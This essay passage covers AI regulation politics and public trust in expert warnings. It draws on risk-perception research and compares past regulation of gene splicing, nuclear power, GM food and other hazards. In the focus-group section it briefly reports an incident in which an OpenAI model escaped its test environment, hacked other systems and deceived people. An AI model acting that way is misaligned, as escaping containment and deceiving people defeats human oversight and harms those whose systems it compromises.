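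Anthropic said the draft followed proposals it had been making publicly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After criticism, the company's head of federal affairs conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Neither bill has become law.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national framework that would replace those laws without creating a new regulator.

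### A ban, a lawsuit and a statement

Other campaigners renewed the 2023 letter's demand. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law either. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a movement called Team Human that wants an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

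The hard part of any such ban is defining a precursor. A company can get around a short list of traits by building something equally dangerous that lacks them, but a long list may cover products that millions of people already use, which is Reason's objection.

On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity. The companies have said in public, and Anthropic has also told investors, that their products might be dangerous, which defendants usually deny.

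The plaintiffs still face a difficult case. California requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, though its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count the staff time it spent responding to the practice it is challenging. The plaintiffs must also persuade a judge that building a lawful product is unfair because of what a later version might do. If quoting companies' warnings in court helps plaintiffs win, companies will have a good reason to stop giving them.

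On 18 November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, the Center for AI Safety and others published the MisAnthropic Statement. It begins by saying that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)). The signers, who disagree about almost everything else, include Nobel and Turing winners and Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a founder of a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible (Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026)). The sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, which also counts more than 1,000 signatures on the statement.

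### Advertising or capture

Critics say that AI companies use talk of extinction as advertising, because it makes their products seem very powerful. They also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which here means frightening legislators into passing rules that protect them from competitors. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large companies were promoting the idea of extinction to bring in rules that would burden open-source rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

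The evidence that the warnings are advertising is mostly circumstantial. Elon Musk signed the letter asking for a pause two weeks after registering his own AI company. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so leaving this one out would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits.

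There is better evidence that companies call for regulation in general but resist specific rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models. A month later Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act's rules for general-purpose systems. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It then drafted a bill that safety advocates thought too weak.

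Some of the experts who warn about AI gained nothing from doing so or gave something up, which is not how people behave when they are advertising a product. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them. Bengio, a professor, advised people in October 2026 to leave the frontier companies if they put safety first.

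The laws do not look like a plan to keep out small competitors. Most of California's duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, which spares newcomers. Companies that would have gained from such a plan also fought the rules. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict state rules, including Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

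Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. The company said the law would make official what it and other leading laboratories already did, so complying required little change. A better test is whether a company supports a rule that would stop it from doing something profitable. Anthropic came closest to this in 2024, when it wrote that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs, but it did not endorse the bill.

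Capture can also mean weak rules that crowd out stronger ones, and the critics have a good case on this point. A federal law that overrides the states, lets evaluators certify themselves and makes a model hard to block would suit a leading company even if it covered no other company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid of rules being enforced against itself than worried about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. The administration is hostile to Anthropic, which gives the company some reason for that fear, but the fear affects the bill the same way whether or not it is justified.

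The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, one for profit and the other for moral reasons. Yandle argued that the Baptists' sincerity did not stop the bootleggers from benefiting. The evidence on AI fits this well. Many of the people giving the warnings clearly believe them, and the companies have still steered the resulting rules towards ones they can accept.

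### Popular rules that few people vote on

Americans support AI regulation by large margins. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and security, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred faster development. In a Future of Life Institute poll that autumn, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until scientists prove it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Pew's 2024 surveys found almost no gap between the public and AI experts on this question, with 58% of the public and 56% of experts worrying more that government would do too little about AI than too much.

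Support for a particular bill is less solid, because most respondents first hear of it from the pollster. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% of Californians in favour of SB 1047 and 13% against. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it as creating a new state agency that could impose huge fines, and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Both polls can be accurate about how people react to a description, but neither measured what voters would think of Newsom a year after a veto.

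When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, at most about 1% mentioned AI or advancing technology. Suppose a member of Congress has 300,000 voters, of whom 240,000 favour compulsory audits but only 3,000 would change their vote over AI. She risks at most 1% of the vote by ignoring the issue. If she supports audits, a well-funded opponent may spend millions attacking her, probably in advertisements about something else. Doing nothing is safer for her, even though four-fifths of her voters want the audits.

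Public opinion has had more effect when it could block a proposal. In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. State attorneys general, parents' groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The objectors mostly talked about children, fraud and artists rather than extinction. Removing the ban also left California free to enact SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

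AI's low ranking may be changing. Hashim writes that AI safety was a much less prominent political issue in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan were drafting their bill, than in October, after the summer's incidents. He expects stronger state laws soon. This helps explain why the timing of Anthropic's draft angered its critics. A federal law that overrides the states would lock in the rules just as voters were starting to pay attention, and only Congress could change them.

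## What warnings and reassurances do to trust in experts

Hardly anyone can check whether a reactor's emergency pumps will work or whether a company can control its newest AI model. People have to decide whose word to take, and they can judge experts partly by how their earlier statements turned out. An expert can lose credibility if an accident follows a reassurance, or if years pass without an accident after a warning.

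### Good and bad news about a nuclear plant

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the ratings of 30 hazards, thought that people build trust slowly and can lose it after a single mistake, an idea called the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that public conflicts over risk come from a participatory democracy in which technological and social changes steadily destroy trust, rather than from ignorance.

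To test it, he and his colleagues gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant. Some were good, such as careful training of employees, and others bad, such as falsified records. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much on a seven-point scale. They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the published data record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management* (1998).

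Slovic's original paper gave only the share of students who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, used all the answers and still found that bad news affected trust more than good news. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad item scored −4.73 and the average good item +3.07. If the effects added up, managers would need about three pieces of good news to make up for two of bad news. But the students judged every item in isolation, so their ratings don't show whether the effects add up.

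Slovic's explanation was that bad news usually comes as a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often vague. A day when a reactor runs safely hardly counts as an event. People may also find bad news more believable. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2001 that people were more inclined to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than one that it was safe.

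Eiser and White then separated news about single events from news about policies that govern many events. Bad news affected trust much more than good news when it concerned events (5.10 against 2.50, ignoring the signs), but only slightly more when it concerned policies (4.35 against 3.64). In a second study with new items, good and bad policies had almost exactly the same effect. A plant that wants people to trust it therefore gains more from announcing a lasting rule than from publicising a single good event. The good news that raised trust most in Slovic's list was that a local board had the authority to close the plant, which meant people did not have to rely on the managers alone.

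### What people believed beforehand

Most people already disliked nuclear power when psychologists began these experiments, so they expected bad news about it. To test whether this explained why bad news had affected trust more than good news, Eiser and White described the same 12 events as happening in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for drug companies.

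*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food industry, which also found that existing trust tends to persist. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, they also considered bad news more informative than good news. Someone who starts out distrustful will therefore learn little from a company's good record.

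In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain similar questions about GM food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but this was mostly because more people opposed GM food than supported it. People with firm views, for or against, read the news as confirming those views. Among people with intermediate views, bad news still had more effect. The asymmetry principle therefore seems to hold best for undecided people, who are a large group in disputes over new technologies.

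Real accidents move opinion less than the principle might suggest. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 km from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and again afterwards. Opposition grew only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones well.

Experiments on workers' trust in their own managers give the principle more support. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) found that open communication about risks at work raised the trust of 393 student nurses less than a lack of communication lowered it.

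### Trusting one side more than the other

Trust in a single institution is a poor guide to whether people support a technology. James (2006) describes the evidence on biotechnology as mixed, with trust having little or no effect in some experiments and a weak effect in surveys. Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen (2003) suggested in *The “trust gap” hypothesis* that this is because people hear competing claims in a public dispute, so their support depends on how much more they trust one side than the other.

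Suppose people in two countries rate the trustworthiness of scientists at 6 out of 10, but people in the first country rate environmental campaigners at 3 and people in the second rate them at 8. When scientists and campaigners disagree about GM crops, people in the first country will tend to believe the scientists and people in the second will tend to believe the campaigners. A pollster who asked only about scientists would have no reason to expect this difference.

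Priest and her colleagues compared a 1999 European survey with a telephone survey of Americans in 2000. Knowledge, education and trust in particular institutions were only weakly related to support for biotechnology. Differences in trust between pairs of institutions, however, predicted each country's support for several uses of biotechnology. The researchers concluded that these differences, rather than knowledge or education, explained why Europeans and Americans reacted differently.

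The hypothesis explains how British ministers' mistaken assurances about BSE could have helped opponents of GM food without making those opponents more trusted. However, the comparison covered only a small number of countries, and people may also decide whom to trust based on whether they like the technology. The hypothesis is also less useful for explaining disputes within a profession. When Paul Christiano and a spokesperson for an AI company disagree about whether a model is safe, both are AI experts, so a person's general trust in AI experts will not determine which one that person believes.

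### Speaking for and against one's own interest

An expert who says a technology is safe often gains if people believe it. Mark Ptashne may have been right to tell the Cambridge council in 1976 that gene splicing was less dangerous than crossing the street, but his own research depended on the council's agreement. A listener who cannot judge the evidence has to consider that he might have said the same thing even if it were false.

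A warning from an expert who has a reason to keep quiet is more informative than a reassurance from the same expert. Petty, Fleming and colleagues wrote in 2002 that research had consistently found that people seem more trustworthy when they argue against the position listeners expect them to take. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, students read a convicted criminal's views on the power of the courts. He persuaded hardly anyone when he said that prosecutors should have less power, but he was very persuasive when he said that they should have more. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found in 1978 that a politician who spoke up for the environment was more convincing when his audience was pro-business.

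These experiments involved individuals whose interests were obvious, but companies' interests are harder to judge. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported in 2005 that people found a company more credible when it revealed its own crisis than when somebody else did. That supports candour, but it also means that a company that knows this may confess out of self-interest.

The difficulty is greater with AI because critics already suspect that the warnings are advertising. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Many people took this as either a blunder or deliberate marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). An employee's warning can hurt his employer, help it, or both, so listeners cannot easily tell whether he is speaking against his own interest.

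Giving something up should make a warning more credible, as when Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares or Geoffrey Hinton left Google. No published experiment seems to have compared warnings about AI from people who resigned, people who stayed and chief executives, although such an experiment would be cheap to run.

Scientists who warn people often also ask for a policy, and many worry that this makes them look partisan. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, cites evidence that the public usually doesn't think less of them for it. In a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, Americans read a post by a fictional climate scientist. They found him as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants as when he only described research, but less credible when he called for more nuclear plants. So scientists' credibility may depend more on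 which policy they ask for than on whether they ask for one.

### When events contradict the expert

Suppose a nuclear operator says that the chance of a serious accident in the next ten years is 1%, and a critic says that it is 25%. A resident thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. An accident is 25 times as likely if the critic is right, so if one happens, the resident should give the operator's figure only about a 4% chance of being right. If ten years pass without an accident, she should raise that chance only from 50% to about 57%. Even someone who reasoned perfectly would therefore lose trust faster than she gained it, as long as accidents were rare, so the asymmetry principle does not have to be a bias.

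The same calculation supports the person who warns. After ten years without an accident, the critic's figure still has a 43% chance of being right. The critic had said that an accident probably would not happen, so the quiet years do not prove the critic wrong, though it is easy to think they do.

In further experiments, White and Eiser tested how people actually react to warnings and reassurances, using four terms borrowed from research on how people detect faint signals. A manager who says there is danger can be right (a hit) or wrong (a false alarm), and one who says there is none can be right (an all clear) or wrong (a miss). They wrote an open and a concealed version of each outcome at a nuclear plant, and asked about 60 people how each would change their trust in the managers.

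In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006), managers who treated a situation as dangerous gained trust on average (+0.37), and those who treated it as safe lost trust (the paper prints −1.96, but its other averages imply −0.96). Openness also raised trust. Being right made no significant difference, because one kind of mistake raised trust. Managers who shut the plant and warned residents about an incident that turned out to be a faulty warning system gained more trust than those who gave an open and correct warning. The paper calls this the "False Alarm Effect".

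Trust fell heavily only when managers wrongly treated a danger as safe and then hid the mistake. It fell much less when they admitted that they had ignored signs of corrosion, even though the result was a toxic leak. Three Mile Island was close to the worst case, because most people thought the operator had hidden the danger. In another experiment, people trusted a doctor less after the doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, and they also trusted doctors in general somewhat less. An AI company that hides an accident could similarly reduce trust in its more careful competitors.

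The False Alarm Effect probably has limits. The people in these experiments lost nothing in the imaginary shutdown, unlike a family that evacuates or a farmer who cannot sell sheep, and they heard about only one alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that operators who work with automatic warning systems respond more slowly, or less often, after many false alarms. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* adds that a false alarm from an automated system typically reduces trust less than a miss does. Each false alarm may therefore do little damage to trust, but nobody knows how many a human expert can make before people stop listening.

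A warning can also look false because people heeded it. If they take precautions and no harm follows, observers cannot easily tell whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. Gene splicing is an unusual case because researchers later tested part of the hazard directly.

### Did the false alarm cost biologists trust?

The 1974 alarm over gene splicing was a warning followed by no harm, but nobody seems to have measured its long-term effect on trust in biologists. The General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since the early 1970s, shows relatively stable and high confidence in scientists, according to *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists*, so the alarm probably did no great damage to trust in science as a whole. But the survey did not ask about biologists separately, and so few people had heard of gene splicing in 1974 that even a sharp loss of trust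 among those who had would hardly have changed the national average.

We have only individual reactions, and they differ. Although Maxine Singer had been one of the first to urge caution, a Cambridge councillor treated her as an interested party in 1976. An alderman in Somerville was still citing the scientists' fears five years later. He had apparently believed the warning but not the later reassurance, as we would expect from White and Eiser's results. If this was common, the alarm did little to reduce trust in the biologists' warnings, but made it harder for them to persuade people that the danger had passed.

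Nanotechnology is a weaker comparison. The scientists surveyed by Dietram Scheufele and colleagues in 2007 were more worried than the public about health and pollution, and ASU News' *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists* reports that the public still trusted them more than any other source. But most people had probably not heard about the scientists' worries, so their trust doesn't show how they would have reacted to a public warning.

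### Trust and warnings in the case of AI

Critics of warnings about extinction say the warnings distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. One group read five headlines about catastrophic risks, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that only the content differed.

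Reading about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not weaken their belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment it strengthened that belief slightly. The main sign that it distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third, larger experiment.

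The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms. But the critics also worry about how newspapers use their space and how legislators use their time, which the experiments did not cover. The researchers also did not ask whether people trusted the experts who gave the warnings.

Surveys of trust in AI scientists are not encouraging. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, analysed national samples of American adults, who rated different kinds of scientists from 1 to 5:

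| February 2025 | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 |

People thought AI scientists were nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. Overall views of AI scientists had not changed significantly since 2024. Liberals and conservatives also differed much less about AI scientists than about scientists in general, so a warning may have a better chance of reaching both.

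The low score for unintended consequences is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect trust in the scientists who warned about them. Some of the best-known AI scientists had spent two years telling the public that their field might have terrible unintended consequences, and a person who believed Hinton would give AI scientists a low mark on that question.

Trust in companies and governments is no higher. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, the figures were only slightly lower, at 55% and 53%. Gallup and Bentley University found that 31% of Americans in 2025 trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. This trust rose during two years of warnings about extinction,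 but the question covered all businesses, including those that use AI without developing it.

Trust in an AI company can also mean several things. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages answers to three questions: how much people trust AI companies, whether they think the makers of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they think the makers can control every version of an AI. A frank warning might raise a company's score on safety and lower its score on control, and the average would hide both changes. An NBC News poll cited in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) found that only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively in spring 2026, but this measures opinion of the technology rather than trust in anyone.

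Warnings about extinction also seem to be a poor way to persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group and those about risks to jobs and children did best.

The research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI in focus groups in July and August 2026. The first script used the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the researchers replaced the three men with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The new script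 was much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The groups were small, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully explain the result. But the result fits Slovic's explanation of the asymmetry, since a definite event persuaded people who had dismissed a general warning. It also means that many people may believe AI companies' warnings only after the kind of accident that makes the companies harder to trust.

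## Whether the direction of the gap explains the rules

American biologists wrote their own rules for gene splicing and relaxed most of them within five years. European governments wrote the rules for GM food, and most of those are still in force after more than twenty years. Biologists raised the alarm about gene splicing, while shoppers and campaigners raised it about GM food, so the kind of rule may depend on whether experts or the public became afraid first.

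That idea contains three claims that can be tested separately. The self-regulation hypothesis is that when experts raise the alarm, their own profession writes technical rules and revises them quickly. The lock-in hypothesis is that when the public raises the alarm, legislatures and courts make the rules, which are then hard to undo. The backlash hypothesis is that when experts make rules without involving lay people, somebody challenges those rules later.

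| | Gene splicing (US) | Nuclear power (US) | GM food (Europe) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who feared first | Biologists close to the work | A few insiders, then residents and campaigners | Shoppers, campaigners and some governments | Specialists in AI risk and some leading researchers |
| Who wrote the rules | A committee of scientists at the NIH | Federal regulators, pushed by courts and Congress | National governments and the European Parliament | Companies, then state and EU legislators |
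| What evidence could change them | Tests of whether K-12 could spread or cause disease | Reactor tests and accidents | Safety data for a single crop, though none would remove the label | Nothing specific, since companies mostly write their own safety plans |
| How long they lasted | Five years for K-12 | About 50 years for the main radiation principle, which regulators now want to drop | Since 1990, with some gene-edited plants exempt from 2028 | Since 2025 |
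| Who contested them | Cambridge residents, members of Congress, then biologists | Utilities, and objectors who wanted stricter rules | The US, Canada and Argentina, seed companies | AI companies and the White House, and campaigners who want stricter rules |

Gene splicing fits the self-regulation hypothesis and GM food fits the lock-in hypothesis, but the nuclear power and AI columns fit less neatly. Advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission doubted a reactor's safety in 1956, when most Americans liked nuclear power, so the first row depends on whether a few worried insiders count. With AI, experts warned of extinction, but legislators in California, New York and Brussels wrote the binding rules.

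### Nuclear power in France and the United States

The four technologies differ in many ways besides who feared them. Comparing countries that dealt with the same technology removes some of those differences.

In March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a plan to start 13 large reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on it. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered reactors of a few standard designs, and by 1990 nuclear plants supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered in the late 1970s.

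In 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues compared national surveys from France and the United States and found that the French rated the risk of nuclear power about as high as Americans did. But the French had more trust in the experts and officials who ran the industry, and more of them thought their country needed nuclear power.

French opponents also had fewer ways to stop a plant than American opponents, who could question the utility's engineers at a licensing hearing and then go to court. The French could speak at a public inquiry, but its findings did not bind the government. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville, and one of them died in clashes with the police, but construction continued. Opponents won at Plogoff in Brittany, where President Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant after his election in 1981.

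France had little oil or gas of its own, and its utility could borrow with state backing, so the lack of hearings is only part of the explanation. Still, countries with similar levels of public fear had very different rules.

### GM food and national habits

Most Americans wanted strict rules for genetic engineering in 1986, and most said GM food was unsafe in 2014. Yet the US made safety consultations voluntary, while Europe required approval and labels.

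*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) attributes such differences to national habits of government. It compares how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and GM crops. In Jasanoff's account, Americans tend to let companies and individuals try new things and let the courts handle complaints afterwards. The British Parliament sets a framework and leaves expert bodies to decide particular cases. Germany prefers to settle questions in advance with strict, clear laws.

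Fertility treatment shows the pattern. American clinics could choose which embryo tests to offer, and some advertised sex selection. In Britain, an authority licensed every clinic. German law let doctors create only as many embryos as they would implant, up to a maximum of three. Germany was similarly strict with GM crops in 2004, when it set up a national register of GM fields and required GM growers to compensate neighbours whose crops they contaminated.

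GEN (2005), a biotechnology trade magazine, summarises Jasanoff's view that Americans thought they were regulating products, the British thought they were regulating the process of genetic engineering, and Germans also worried about the political programme behind it. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of her book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that policymakers in all three countries claimed scientific authority for their choice.

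Jasanoff's account explains how a country can be strict about one use of biology and relaxed about another without changing how it decides. Britain had some of Europe's most permissive rules on stem cells and was reluctant about GM crops, but in both cases it relied on official bodies to examine uncertainties case by case. The account is hard to test, though. President George W. Bush's limits on stem cell research seem at odds with American permissiveness, and Jasanoff explains them by Bush's need to hold an electoral coalition together. If electoral needs can override national habits in that case, they could do so in others.

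The order of events in Europe is also a problem for the lock-in hypothesis. In 1990, the European Community made approval compulsory for every genetically modified organism. When a working party of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics began studying GM crops in January 1998, there was "little visible public anxiety" about them in Britain. Campaigners in Denmark and Germany had been active since the 1980s and may have influenced the 1990 law, but the British public's alarm came later and helped make an existing system stricter.

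Britain then tried to repair trust by consulting more people. The government set up a commission with a wide membership and held a national debate called "GM Nation?" in 2003. Afterwards it approved one GM maize and refused two other crops. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because of the conditions attached to the approval.

### Gene splicing in Britain and the United States

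Britain and the United States both responded to the biologists' letter of July 1974, so this is the closest of the three comparisons. Experts worried first in both countries, but the rules that followed differed.

The NIH's advisory committee consisted almost entirely of scientists at first. Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which began work in 1976, was to have 19 members. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, lists them as a chairman, eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four people representing the public, and two managers. A union of scientific and technical staff had lobbied for the workers' seats. The first list of members, in Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament, included people from the companies Beecham and ICI but no unionists. The minister promised to add them after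 consultations.

Britain also had a suitable law already. From August 1978, regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act required anyone planning gene-splicing experiments to notify GMAG and the safety inspectorate. This covered companies, which Congress failed to bring under the American guidelines. (An early draft had defined genetic manipulation so loosely that critics said it covered making yoghurt and having children.)

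Nothing like the Cambridge hearings happened in Britain. Russell believes that trust in GMAG's mixed membership, together with the unions' support, kept concern from spreading. This is the best evidence for the backlash hypothesis, but secrecy is another possible explanation. GMAG's members had to sign the Official Secrets Act, and much of the British system operated in private, so potential opponents had less to object to.

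The lay members also had less power than one would expect from their numbers. Civil servants chose the public's representatives without publishing any criteria, and after two years they asked Jerome Ravetz, a historian of science and one of the more critical representatives, to leave. When companies worried about trade secrets, GMAG stopped showing sensitive proposals to members who had a conflict of interest or would not sign a confidentiality declaration. The unionists refused any secrecy that compromised their duty to their members. Hansard (1978) records a question to the minister about why the chairman had "banned" them.

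A sister committee for dangerous germs had only expert members. In February 1976 its inspector visited a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham and overlooked the lack of an airlock and a shower because he trusted the experienced virologist in charge. In August 1978 a photographer who worked at the university fell ill with smallpox and later died. The scientific staff's union published a confidential report that revealed the inspection's failings. The accident eventually led the government to add union members to the committee, whose membership had not changed during years of public confidence in experts. GMAG never faced such an accident, so nobody knows whether its lay members would have insisted on an airlock.

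The government abolished GMAG in 1984. In Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group*, a minister says that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared". He moved the work to a committee under the Health and Safety Commission. British laboratories still have to notify the authorities before they start work with genetically modified organisms. The same alarm among biologists led to lasting legal duties in Britain and guidelines tied to funding in the United States.

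### X-rays, radon and nanotechnology

If the direction of the gap determined the rules, other hazards that worried experts more than the public should have led to rules like the NIH's. Two such hazards involve radiation. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) attributes the public's calm about medical X-rays partly to trust in the people who manage them and the direct benefit to the patient.

The medical professions wrote the early X-ray rules. Many of the first radiologists and technicians suffered burns and cancers, and in 1921 British doctors and physicists formed a committee to write safety advice. An international congress of radiologists set up a similar body in 1928. These rules and their successors limit doses for staff but not for patients, because a doctor is supposed to judge whether each scan is worthwhile. Between the early 1980s and 2006, the average American's yearly dose from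 medicine rose from about 0.5 to 3 millisieverts, largely because of CT scans. It fell by about a quarter over the next ten years, as radiologists discouraged unnecessary scans and manufacturers built machines that used less radiation.

Limiting X-ray use outside medicine took legislation. From the 1920s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers their feet inside new shoes. Specialists were warning about the machines by the late 1940s. Pennsylvania banned them in 1957, and many other states followed. Customers had not been worried, so the caution that led to these laws came from experts.

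Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. In December 1984 an engineer named Stanley Watras set off the radiation alarms at a new nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The source turned out to be his own home, where radon was at almost 700 times the level at which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now advises people to act. The agency estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States.

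Congress passed a radon law in 1988, but it mainly paid for surveys, advice and help to the states. Lifelong exposure at the EPA's action level would give lung cancer to about 7 in 1,000 people who had never smoked. Spending 70 years at the legal radiation limit for the public near a nuclear plant would give a person about a 3.5 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer. The plant's owner has to obey that limit, but homeowners can ignore the radon advice, and most have never tested their homes. Some states have had more success by requiring builders to fit new houses with pipes that carry the gas away.

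Governments first asked companies to volunteer information about nanotechnology. A British scheme received about a dozen submissions from 2006 to 2008. The EPA started its own scheme in January 2008. After a year, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and the EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale were missing. France made reporting compulsory in 2013, and the United States adopted a one-time reporting rule in 2017. The European Union has required the word "nano" on cosmetics labels since 2013. Biologists had complied with a voluntary moratorium in 1974, but they had no products to protect at the time.

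### Mirror-image bacteria

The most recent case resembles the alarm of 1974 more closely. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the units of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, might fail to recognise it. Most antibiotics would not work either, because they fit only the natural form of their targets.

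Nobody has made mirror bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in *Science* that they should not be created, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria had previously tried to make them, and the German government's committee on biological safety examined the warning and supported its main findings. ECOticias reports that nearly 100 experts signed a similar statement at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium.

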